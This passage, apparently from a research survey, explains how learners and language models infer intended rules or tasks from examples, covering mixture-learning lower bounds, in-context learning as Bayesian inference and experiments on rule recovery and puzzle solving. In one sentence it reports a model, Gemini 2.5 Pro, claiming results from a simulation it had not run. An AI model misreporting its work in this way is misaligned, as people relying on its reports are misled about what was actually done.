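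*Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (2026) explains that standard distance-based and spectral methods have the same guarantees for yes-or-no answers as for Gaussian measurements, and that hardness results for yes-or-no answers carry over to Gaussians with a slightly smaller separation.

The result closest to the ticket example is in *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Mixtures of Linear Classifiers* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Sun, 2023). In their model, each case is a list of $n$ numbers, and each of $r$ hidden rules gives the label yes if its own weighted sum of those numbers is at least zero. For each case, one rule picked at random supplies the label. As long as no rule is too rare, a number of samples polynomial in $n$, $r$ and the inverse of the separation is enough to determine the rules. But the known algorithms need more than polynomially many samples and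 steps, and Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that methods that use the data only through averages cannot do substantially better.

### Discovering goals and choosing between known ones

One of the simplest constructions behind that proof shows why discovery is hard. Suppose only two of the $n$ numbers matter, so that each case is a point on a plane, and 101 rules point in evenly spaced directions around a circle. For any case, either 50 or 51 rules give a yes. If each case gets an anonymous label from a randomly chosen employee, the share of yes answers alternates between 49.5% and 50.5% across 202 narrow slices of the plane. Even a learner that knew where the slices were would need about 110,000 labels to tell this pattern from coin tosses with a 5% chance of error. A learner that doesn't know which two numbers matter also has to find the slices.

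Now suppose the learner has the list of rules and a batch of flawless labels from one employee. Fewer than 200 labels are enough to pick out her rule from all 101 with a 95% chance of success. Neighbouring rules still disagree on only about 2% of cases, much like the intended rule and the keyword rule, but the learner now knows the candidates and knows that all the labels come from the same employee.

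The same contrast appears in the driver example. Suppose two known preferred speeds are one unit apart, and measurements scatter around either with a standard deviation of 10. Determining which speed a driver prefers, with a 5% chance of error, takes about 1,100 measurements of that driver, and this number grows with the square of the standard deviation. Discovering two unknown kinds of driver from one measurement per driver can take on the order of $10^{12}$ measurements.

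So the exponential lower bounds apply when someone has to work out from unsorted data what the goals are. They do not imply that it is exponentially hard to tell which of two stated goals a person has. But writing down the candidates does not always avoid the bounds. $F$ and $G$ are both fully specified, and choosing between them under noise still takes on the order of $\sigma^{12}$ measurements, because each is a theory about the whole population. Similarly, a company trying to determine which of two accounts of its workforce is right may face the hard problem even if it could easily classify any one employee.

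There are two other reasons to be cautious about applying these bounds to intentions. First, they describe the worst arrangement of components, and nobody has shown that human goals are arranged that way. A few distinct goals would be easy to learn, while a group of similar goals would resemble the tight clusters that make the bounds very large. Second, the positive results depend on the exact shape of the components. The sixth moments of $F$ and $G$ differ by only about 4% before any noise is added. A slight departure from a bell curve in real drivers' speeds could produce a difference of this size by itself, in which case the learner would be fitting details of its own assumptions.

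Whoever collects the data can also partly control the separation. Averaging four measurements from the same driver halves the scatter. When the two kinds of driver overlap heavily, this reduces the number of drivers in Hardt and Price's guarantee by a factor of about 4,000, but it requires four times as many measurements per driver.

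## How do language models infer a task from examples in the prompt?

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. After that, a few examples in the prompt are often enough for them to do a task, with no change to their weights. This ability is called in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with the examples "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". If the prompt then ends with "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Without examples, the task would be unclear, because "Albert Einstein was" could continue with "physicist", "German" or "wise" (*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, 2026).

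Xie and colleagues explain this ability as inference about a hidden task. In their account, each pretraining document comes from one of many tasks, such as writing short biographies, but isn't labeled with its task. Pretraining text is therefore a mixture, and each document is a group in the earlier sense because all of it comes from the same task. The model has to discover the tasks during pretraining, which is the hard problem from the previous section. Given a prompt, it only has to choose among tasks it has already learned.

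### The odds after n examples

If the examples are independent once the task is fixed, each one multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, as with the labelled tickets. When they come from the intended task $\phi^*$, the log odds against a rival $\phi$ therefore rise by the KL divergence per example on average. After $n$ examples, written $D_n$, this gives

$$\frac{P(\phi^* \mid D_n)}{P(\phi \mid D_n)} \approx \frac{P(\phi^*)}{P(\phi)}\; e^{\,n\,\mathrm{KL}(\phi^* \| \phi)}.$$

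The odds in favour of the intended rule grow exponentially in $n$ times the KL divergence. For the two ticket rules with 5% of labels wrong, that divergence was about 0.053 per ticket. A model that starts at 1,000 to 1 against the intended rule therefore reaches even odds after about 130 tickets on average, and 1,000 to 1 in favour after about 260.

The model never has to name the task. It predicts the output for a new input $x$ by averaging over tasks:

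$$P(y \mid x, D_n) = \sum_{\phi} P(y \mid x, \phi)\, P(\phi \mid x, D_n).$$

We have good reason to expect a trained network to come close to this average. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, and Wakayama and Suzuki proved that the average is the unique best predictor when tasks are drawn at random from a known distribution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) restates the theorem and calls a network's excess error the "Bayes gap". A network with no Bayes gap would still have some error, because uncertainty about the task in the prompt also limits performance, as *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes.

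### The error from joining unrelated examples

Prompts differ from pretraining text. A biography might give a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation, whereas the prompt above jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. This jump is improbable under any task, but if it is less probable under the intended task than under a rival, it is evidence for the rival.

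Xie and colleagues work out when the examples outweigh these joins. They assume that each task is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and produces a token at each step. For examples of $k$ tokens, the intended task is distinguishable if every rival satisfies

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\phi^* \| \phi) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side adds up the evidence from every token in one example, both input and output. On the right, $\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$ limits how far the separator between examples, such as a line break, can favour the rival, and $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ limits the error from starting each example in an unusual state. When this condition holds, the model's predictions become the best possible as the number of examples goes to infinity. If it fails, adding more examples doesn't help, because each one adds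 another separator and another start. Making the examples longer can help, because it adds evidence without adding either.

The proof needs several further assumptions:

- The model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly, and the intended task is one of the pretraining tasks.
- Only certain hidden states produce the separator, and they always produce it. No rival task uses it much more often than the intended one.
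- Examples in the prompt start much as text after a separator starts under the intended task. The tolerated difference is a quarter of the gap in probability between the two likeliest labels.
- Under the intended task, every move between states has some minimum probability and every token can occur. Otherwise one odd join could give the right task a probability of zero.

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) replaced the infinite limit with a finite number of examples and dropped the hidden Markov models. Its theorem uses three constants. The first, $c_1$, measures how nearly independent two passages are when a line break separates them, with 1 meaning full independence. The second, $c_2$, is a lower bound on the probability of any token in any context, so that any two passages can be joined with nonzero probability. The third, $c_3$, is a lower bound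 on the prior probability of any task, since a model could hardly recognise a task with a prior probability near zero. Pretraining only has to be approximately right, but its error must shrink as the training data grow.

The tasks must also be far enough apart. If $\Delta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the smallest KL divergence between the intended task and any other, the proof requires

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{KL}} > 8 \ln \frac{1}{c_1 c_2}.$$

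(The main theorem omits the factor of 8, but the lemma used to prove it includes it.) Under these conditions, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is polynomial in example length, $1/\Delta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the logarithms of the other quantities.

The last condition is that, for every input, the best label's probability must exceed the next best's by at least $4(1-c_1^2)$. A gap in probability cannot exceed 1, so a task can meet this condition only if $c_1$ is at least about 0.87. Wies and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that consecutive paragraphs are not highly dependent, but requiring such a high $c_1$ is a strict version of that assumption, because the bound has to hold for any two passages. Ordinary paragraphs violate it whenever the second repeats an unusual name from the first.

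### Why near rivals fall outside the theorems

The threshold on $\Delta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is very high. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the floor $c_2$ must be below 1/50,000, so the threshold is at least $8 \ln 50{,}000$, or about 87. On average, each example would have to multiply the odds against every rival by more than $10^{37}$. Only one ticket in 50 separates the intended rule from the keyword rule, and such a ticket multiplies the odds by 19.

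Two rules for labelling the same tickets can never meet the condition if the label is a single token. The tickets are equally probable under both rules, so all the evidence for one rule over the other comes from the label. The rival rule gives any label a probability above $c_2$, so a label can contribute at most $\ln(1/c_2)$, which is below the threshold even without the factor of 8. The theorem therefore covers recognising that the task is to label support tickets, because such text looks very different from a list of nationalities, but not recognising which labelling rule the employee has in mind. Wies and colleagues prove that the result still holds when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped, which is possible only because the inputs supply enough evidence without them.

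Xie and colleagues' condition also excludes near rivals. With ten hidden states, the least likely starting state has a probability of at most 1/10, so $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ is at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. That is more than 40 times the 0.053 that a ticket provides on average.

Models may still infer the right task in these cases, even without a guarantee. The error terms describe the worst case, in which every join favours the rival. Two rules for the same tickets may well make the joins equally improbable, in which case the joins cancel out of the odds and even weak evidence from labels accumulates. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) uses a different model of how prompts arise and requires only that the KL divergence between any two tasks be above zero. Its guarantee therefore covers near rivals, although ruling them out still takes many examples.

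Xie and colleagues also prove a weaker result for tasks that are not distinguishable. If tasks that are close together also make similar predictions, the extra error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples, even if the model never settles on the right task. This is useful when all errors are about equally serious, but less reassuring when a rare error, such as missing an urgent ticket, is much worse than the others.

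### Recognising a task or learning one

The theorems concern an idealised model. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that Xie and colleagues did not prove that arbitrary prompts in ordinary language lead to Bayesian inference. They did test the idea on small networks trained on text from five artificial tasks. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted. Networks trained on only one task or on random text did not learn from examples in the prompt. The networks also failed on tasks missing from pretraining. But reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, whereas a product of likelihood ratios is the same in any order.

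In early experiments on large models, Min and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the labels in the prompt with random ones barely affected performance. This seemed to support the idea that examples only point to a task the model already knows. A model that ignores labels this way can recognise a task such as sentiment classification, but it cannot distinguish two rules that differ only in their labels. Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore separated task recognition, which relies on what the model already knows, from task learning, in which the model learns a new relation between inputs and labels.

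*What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can do more than recognise tasks from pretraining. Li and colleagues changed the labels of standard text-classification tasks to create tasks that were very unlikely to have occurred in pretraining. LLaMA2-70B was close to chance with few examples but scored above 80% with more. When they altered the inputs instead, the model stayed at or below chance however many examples it received. The altered inputs still contained usable information, since a simple statistical classifier trained on the same examples scored about 50%, compared with 41% for guessing.

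Some researchers have concluded that models combine tasks they already know, for instance by judging the sentiment of a review and then translating that judgment into the new label. If so, the hypothesis class contains both individual pretraining tasks and combinations of them. Including combinations makes the class more likely to contain the intended goal, but it also adds other goals that could fit the same examples.

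*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced identifying a task and carrying it out to different attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The model favored the correct label over the other labels after only a few layers, but it favored the labels as a set over unrelated words only much later. This order complicates the view that a model first identifies the task and then carries it out.

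### Tests against exact Bayesian predictions

The strongest agreement with the theory comes from networks whose training data researchers fully control. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from known families and compared them with the exact Bayesian predictor. In one experiment, they trained one network only on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins of every bias. On new sequences from 20% and 80% coins, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the exact calculation of 2.290 bits.

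The networks also made the errors of a Bayesian learner with the wrong hypothesis class. In training, each token stood for a pair of symbols that evolved independently. Feder and Urbanke then scrambled the tokens so that no hypothesis the networks had learned could be right. For one set of sources, they calculated that an avoidable loss of 2.237 bits per token would remain however long the sequence was, and they measured 2.309 bits after 1,024 tokens. The ticket learner also became confident in a wrong rule because its hypotheses did not include the right one.

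Agreement was weaker when the network had to infer the hidden structure separately for each sequence. When the pairing of tokens changed from sequence to sequence, two-layer networks did no better than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairing. Eight-layer networks with more training nearly matched a Bayesian predictor that used it.

Ordinary language models follow the theory more loosely. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted the posterior-odds formula to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to prompts with up to 128 examples. As examples were added, the model's behaviour changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, following the S-shaped curve the formula predicts as the odds pass through 1 to 1. However, the evidence grew like $n^{1-\alpha}$ rather than $n$, the number of examples, so later examples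 counted for less. If the exponent were 1/2 and the first ticket still contributed 0.053, overcoming odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about 17,000 tickets instead of 130.

Other departures concern order and format. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, list earlier findings that models weigh the same evidence differently depending on its position in the prompt, and that they behave like Bayesian learners only on average over many orderings. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 open models sample strings from artificial grammars and tested whether they rated new grammatical strings as more probable than strings made ungrammatical by a few wrong symbols. The results varied widely between models and changed with the symbols used to write the strings. A learner that treated a grammar as the same task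 in any alphabet would not be affected by the choice of symbols, though one whose prior came from real text might be.

### What written reasoning changes

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which brings them much closer to the exact Bayesian calculation. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and gave models the prior probabilities, the probabilities of every experimental result and the results so far. Without this reasoning, every model tested ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B matched the agent throughout. In a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but reported results from one it had not run. When it could run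 code, it wrote the simulation and again matched the agent.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, tested a case closer to choosing between tasks. Models saw a few numbers scattered around an unknown mean and had to predict the next one. The prompt also described where the mean was likely to be, but stated a 10% chance that this description was wrong. The models therefore had to use the examples both to refine their estimate and to judge whether to believe the description.

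This description helps an exact Bayesian predictor as much as 5 extra examples would. It helps a predictor that never updates its trust in the description as much as 0.3 extra examples would. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the exact predictor, and Claude Haiku 5.5 benefited about two thirds as much, measured in extra examples. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 gained the equivalent of about one example.

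When the description was very precise and certain to be right, it helped the exact predictor as much as about 35 examples would. For each of the five models tested without reasoning, it was equivalent to less than a third as many examples. With reasoning, four of six models predicted almost as accurately as the exact predictor. The weakness without reasoning resembles an earlier finding by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that when models were told a coin's bias and then shown flips, the flips influenced their predictions more than the stated bias did.

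In both experiments, the researchers supplied the hypotheses and the probabilities, and the models had to combine them. An employee who pastes twenty labelled tickets into a prompt supplies neither, so the model has to generate the candidate rules "cannot use the service" and "contains down or outage" and estimate how plausible each is before it can apply Bayes' rule. Success at the calculation is therefore only indirect evidence that a model will find the intended rule from examples.

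### The curse of ambiguity

The Bayesian account also assumes that pretraining has taught the model accurate probabilities. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, show that this is hardest for contexts with several valid continuations. They begin with a simplified model, the final layer of a network, which turns an internal summary of the context into probabilities for the next token. Suppose each context has $k$ equally likely continuations out of a vocabulary of $d$ tokens, and the summary consists of $h$ numbers. The number of contexts the layer can store is then proportional to

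$$\frac{h\,d}{k}.$$

Ten valid continuations use about ten times as much capacity as one, because the layer stores ten associations. Representing every such set of continuations exactly also requires $h$ to be at least $2k$.

Ambiguity also slows learning. Each valid continuation appears in only one of every $k$ occurrences of the context, so early in training the error falls at a rate proportional to $1/k$. Training shows one continuation at a time rather than the full set of probabilities, so random variation in which one appears adds an error that contexts with a single continuation don't have.

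Zucchet and colleagues found the same pattern in a small transformer trained on artificial text in which the previous two words fully determined the probabilities of the next. Among equally common contexts, the network made larger errors on the more ambiguous ones, and it consistently gave too much probability to words that could not follow. More parameters or longer training helped all contexts about equally, while a larger $h$, or training on the true probabilities instead of sampled words, helped mainly the ambiguous ones.

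The true probabilities for natural text are unknown, so the study used OLMo-2 13B's predictions as a stand-in and measured how far the smaller OLMo-2 1B's predictions departed from them. The smaller model again did worse on more ambiguous contexts. This evidence is weaker because the larger model also makes errors.

When the examples in a prompt fit several tasks, the prompt has several valid continuations. After "Albert Einstein was", the ideal predictor divides its probability among "physicist", "German", "wise" and other words in proportion to how likely the task behind each word is. If the network has learned this division poorly, its output probabilities don't reliably show how much the examples have left open. However, Zucchet and colleagues studied what networks store in their weights, not how they choose a task from a prompt. A network can sometimes predict well without having stored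 the answer. In some rare contexts that the smaller OLMo model predicted well, it could copy from earlier in the same text.

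## Do language models recover the intended rule from examples?

When a language model gets a rule wrong, either the examples fit several rules or the model failed to find the only one that fit. Most experiments can't distinguish these causes, because nobody has checked which other rules the examples allow. Liu and colleagues could check because they could list every candidate rule in their artificial task.

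### Examples that fit only one rule

The experiment used 48 generated rules over seven or eight attributes, of which at most four affect the answer. In a third of the rules, every condition must hold. In another third, at least one must hold, and in the rest, two of three or three of four must hold. The models saw 100 or 200 examples of each rule, half of them positive. An exhaustive search of the hypothesis class showed that 100 examples identified 47 of the 48 rules and left one rival to the other, while 200 examples identified all 48.

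Most sets contained far more examples than necessary. The median number needed ranged from 14 to 52, as given earlier, and no rule needed more than 76, apart from the one unidentified case. The particular examples that happened to come up accounted for at least 72% of the variation in the number needed, so chance mattered more than the rule itself.

The models used the same examples for two tasks. In one, they predicted the labels of 32 new cases, where guessing would score 50%. In the other, they wrote the rule as a list of attributes and allowed levels, and Liu and colleagues applied that list to new cases. The table gives the range across four models.

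| Conditions that must hold | Accuracy of direct predictions | Accuracy of stated rules | Average number of attributes listed | Stated rules that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72–83% | 52–63% | 7.2–7.5 | 0–6% |
| At least one | 69–80% | 50–51% | 6.9–7.5 | 0% |
| Two of three, or three of four | 67–73% | 51–53% | 6.6–7.5 | 0% |

The models listed nearly every attribute and never produced exactly the right set, though a few stated rules still counted as right because they gave the same answers as the intended rule. The same gap appeared on MONK-1, a standard test problem in which three attributes matter, where direct predictions were 65% to 81% accurate and stated rules were 48% to 52% accurate.

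A stated rule can be partly correct and still score near 50%. Suppose a model states three correct conditions and adds four irrelevant ones, each allowing two of the three levels. If all conditions must hold, the stated rule accepts only about 20% of the positive cases and scores 60%. If one condition is enough, it accepts 80 of every 81 negative cases and scores 51%. Irrelevant attributes alone could therefore explain most of the low scores, but the models also made other mistakes. For attributes that mattered, they gave the right levels at most 71% of the time when all conditions had to hold and at most 24% when one was enough. Most often, they allowed too many levels.

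### Hints and false hints

Liu and colleagues next put parts of the answer in the prompt. Telling the models how many attributes to look for, or giving them the allowed levels without the attributes, raised the share of correct rules to at most 9%. Naming the relevant attributes raised it to between 19% and 84% for rules whose conditions all had to hold, but left it at zero for the other two types of rule.

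When given both the attributes and their levels, the models correctly stated 81% to 100% of the rules that required all conditions or at least one to hold. Liu and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on combining complementary information. However, the models already had information on how the conditions combined, so for these two types the hint gave them the complete rule to copy. For the third type, they still had to find how many conditions must hold. Gemma-2-27B never stated such a rule correctly, while Mistral-Small-24B always did.

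The false hints are more informative. Liu and colleagues added one wrong level to each attribute in the hint and left the examples unchanged. Correct statements became rarer in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and rule type, and in the twelfth the rate was already zero. For rules where one condition is enough, Mistral-Small-24B's rate of correct statements fell from 100% to 16%. The prompt contained at least 100 labelled examples, and some almost certainly contradicted the false hint. The models seem mostly to have copied the hint without checking it against the examples.

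### Whether a wrong statement means the rule is missing

The models' direct predictions were better than their stated rules, so they must have drawn something from the examples that the statements left out. On the same test cases, using the stated rule turned 32% to 39% of a model's correct direct predictions into wrong ones, and it corrected far fewer. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct rule as a list, the models applied it with 64% to 99% accuracy, and with 81% to 100% if they could reason briefly first, so trouble following explicit rules doesn't explain the difference.

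Two possible explanations are that a model has the whole rule but cannot put it into the required form, or that it predicts without the whole rule, for instance from a few of the conditions or from similarity to the labelled examples. The prediction scores fit the second explanation well. Suppose three conditions must all hold and each allows two of the three levels. On a balanced test, checking only one condition gives a score of 74%, and checking two gives 89%. The models scored 72% to 83% on rules of this type. They scored 80% to 99% when the rule was in the prompt, and a model that had the complete rule and used it should have done about as well.

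The statements may still understate what the models could work out. The prompt asked for the list immediately and allowed no other text, so a model had to weigh 100 or 200 examples without writing out any reasoning. Liu and colleagues also tried letting the models reason for a few sentences, or criticise and revise their first answer. Neither helped consistently, but recent models can reason at much greater length. All four are open-weight models from 2024 or January 2025, and none is a frontier model.

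Training a model to state rules can make its predictions worse. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, to state 3,000 rules of the third type. On new rules, the share it stated correctly rose from 0% to 96%, but the accuracy of its direct predictions fell from 64% to 50%, no better than chance, perhaps because it gave every case the same label. So a model that does poorly at one form of answer may still be able to find the rule. Training on both tasks together raised correct statements to 97% and predictions to 98%, and the improvement carried over to the two types of rule that were not in the training data. Because training changed the weights, these results do not show whether the original model had the rule.

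Some rules may also be hard to put into words. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts by following a written instruction, such as marking jokes that end with a surprise. A second model saw only the texts and labels and wrote an instruction that would have produced those labels. To score it, they compared the labels the two instructions gave new texts. They did not compare the wording because a reconstructed rule can sound right without classifying anything correctly.

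Across about 1,200 concepts, one model could convey to the other those that depend on a local pattern, such as the surprise ending, but mostly not those tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice". The trend across model sizes suggests that larger models won't fix this, and adding examples to the instruction helped little. Yet people agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of the concepts that were difficult for the models, so these concepts do have some meaning. In such cases, a demonstrator may have a consistent goal that no model can recover as a written rule.

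Passing this test also doesn't show that the first model followed its instruction. Spangher and colleagues note that a model that ignored the instruction and marked every text longer than the median would pass, because the second model could easily discover that rule. To keep the number of possible interpretations manageable, they assume that the two models consider much the same set of concepts, but a person and a model may share fewer concepts.

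### Newer models on grid puzzles

The best evidence on more recent models comes from puzzles based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 such puzzles with three example pairs and ten test grids each. They checked by hand that the examples made the rule clear, and corrected the 6.2% of puzzles that were inconsistent or ambiguous. A manual check is a weaker guarantee than an exhaustive search. "Clear" here means clear to people, since three pairs of grids will always fit some grue-like rule.

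Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the models with openly available weights, got 63.5% of the test grids right, but no model got all ten test grids right for as many as 24% of the puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B would have done so for about 63% of puzzles if it had either applied the right rule perfectly or failed completely on each one, and for about 1% if its errors had been spread at random over all puzzles. The actual result lies in between, as one would expect from models that often find only part of a rule or apply the right rule unreliably.

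The models' internal activity also suggests that they infer partial rules. Mondorf and colleagues found similar activity for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the full rules differed a great deal. A model could therefore represent the operation without having worked out which objects to apply it to. On puzzles about putting objects in order, which require comparing them with one another, the best score was only 40%.

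In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three stronger models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 480 similar puzzles. They asked each model to give the rule and the finished grid in the same answer. In over 90% of the cases they examined, the grid followed the stated rule, whether or not that rule was correct. These models reasoned before answering, which may be why their stated rules matched their grids much better than in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

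When the puzzles were given as pictures instead of text, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, the reverse of the text results. With access to programming tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models had trouble reading the pictures and often got even the size of the grid wrong. Judging them only by their finished grids would therefore underestimate how much they understood.

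### Which rule models choose when several fit

When the examples fit two rules equally well, a model's answers on cases where the rules disagree show which rule it was already biased towards. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested this on two versions of GPT-3. In one prompt, eight positive reviews were all about films and eight negative ones were all about restaurants, so the labels could stand for sentiment or topic. The models then labelled reviews on which the two rules disagree, such as a positive review of a restaurant.

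The original GPT-3 and a version trained to follow instructions both strongly preferred rules based on opinion to rules based on topic, length or punctuation. With pairs of sentences, the original tended to follow superficial features, such as whether the two sentences shared words, while the instruction-trained version preferred the relation in meaning that the data set was designed to test. Neither had a clear preference when the examples were toxic and harmless comments. A model's later training can therefore change which rule it picks from the same ambiguous examples.

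Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature. The table gives the results for the instruction-trained version, averaged over features and data sets.

| Change to the prompt | Answers that followed the less usual feature |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 54.7% |
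| An explanation after each example | 64.3% |
| Eight of the 16 examples replaced by ones that separate the features | 51.6% |

The last row is far from what Bayes' rule implies. Eight separating examples should multiply the odds in favor of the rule they support by about 43 million, even for a learner that expects 10% of labels to be wrong. The averages also hide large differences between features. With suitable label words, the model sorted texts by genre (government or fiction) 95.5% of the time, up from 28.7%. Instructing it to look for shared words, however, made it do so slightly less often.

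A single example can in principle be enough to separate the intended rule from an alternative. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) used sentences with two features, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. Only one feature determined the label. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of separating the two possible rules, so the chance that both still fit after eight examples is below 1%. An ideal learner makes no mistakes once it has seen a separating example. All the models fell well short of this with up to 20 examples, though the best one, an instruction-trained GPT-3, did better than the human participants.

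A clear instruction worked better for people than for models. With two examples and a sentence naming the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and only the largest instruction-trained models came close. When the instruction didn't name the feature, people and models mostly had to guess, except that people chose the intended rule every time on the negation task. People evidently share a strong expectation that the word "not" matters, which no model showed.

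Tamkin and colleagues then trained the original GPT-3 on 272 prompts in which both features varied, and it caught up with the instruction-trained version on features that were not in this training data. Training on prompts in which only one feature varied, which made the rule obvious, brought no improvement. The gain therefore seems to have come from training in choosing between rules.

### Shortcuts in more recent models

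The models in both studies are now obsolete, but ambiguous examples still mislead much stronger ones. When Beger and colleagues presented their puzzles as text, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right with programming tools, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. But about 27% of the correct grids from both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples in an unintended way, compared with about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain, because roughly 19% of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify.

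In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. This rule fitted every example and gave the right answer on the test grid, but it would fail on most other grids.

The text version represented colours as numbers from 0 to 9, which makes sorting them natural. To someone looking at coloured squares, the "second smallest" colour makes no sense. As with Goodman's "grue", which rules seem plausible depends on the vocabulary the learner starts with. Beger and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people would find the same shortcuts if they saw the numbers. The models' choices also varied between runs. Each model's rule stayed in the same category (intended, unintended or wrong) across three runs on only 54% to 56% of the puzzles.

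On simpler material, language models and people can learn in similar ways. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models an experiment designed for people. The learner has to discover which objects are "wudsy", for example those that are blue or small but not both. The language models matched people's behaviour at least as well as the best Bayesian models of the task, which combine logical operators such as "and" and "not". But the language models and the Bayesian models made different predictions about which rules people infer. So a model whose learning curve resembles people's may not have settled on the rule a person would choose.

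The format of an experiment can also hide a model's uncertainty. A prompt in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) instructs the model to state the rule that best explains a game and not to use words such as "perhaps". Liu and colleagues' format also allowed only one rule. This matters only when more than one rule fits the examples. The most accurate answer would then be to list those rules or ask for a case that distinguishes them, and these prompts don't allow either.

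### Finding the simplest explanation

A preference for simple rules could settle many ambiguous cases if a model can find the simple rule. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models can do so in invented worlds. Each world has a tree of categories with made-up names, arranged like rats within rodents within mammals, and some of its facts are hidden. The model sees observations that follow from the hidden facts and must propose hypotheses that explain them.

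An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it is exactly the set of hidden facts, which is the simplest explanation. A third measure gives partial credit. If $H$ is the set of proposed hypotheses, $H^*$ the set of hidden facts, and $n(h)$ the number of times that hypothesis $h$ occurs in the proofs of the observations, the quality of an answer that explains everything is

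$$q(H) = \frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} n(h)}{\frac{1}{|H^*|}\sum_{h \in H^*} n(h)}.$$

In Sun and Saparov's example, each of the three hidden facts is used three times, so the average is 3. One of these facts is "all rodents are mammals". A clumsier answer replaces it with separate hypotheses about rats and squirrels, and adds that cats are hairy although it already includes the hypothesis that all mammals are hairy. Its five hypotheses are used ten times in total, an average of 2, so its quality is 2/3.

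With one hidden fact and a single level of categories, all the models were over 80% accurate on both the weak and strong measures. With several hidden facts, adding a second level reduced the accuracy of every model except GPT-4o from above 80% to below 50%, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. The newer reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5.4, did better. In shallow worlds they often explained nearly all the observations, but they found the simplest explanation less often, and their success at finding it fell faster as the worlds became deeper.

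One common error was to repeat an observation as a hypothesis, which fits the evidence but predicts nothing new, like answering the number game with "10, 20, 30 and nothing else". Another was to reverse a relation, for instance by proposing that all mammals are cats. Eight worked examples helped somewhat in deeper worlds if the examples were as complex as the question. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on similar problems raised its strong accuracy by 1.5 to 11 percentage points, with the smallest gain in the deepest worlds.

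These results don't show that the models prefer complicated explanations, because a model that prefers simple ones may still fail to find a category that includes both rats and squirrels. An experimenter could measure the preference directly by showing a model both explanations and asking it to choose. Even a model that prefers the simplest rule could miss the intended one, as with the keyword rule for tickets.

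## What do language models do when an instruction has several readings?

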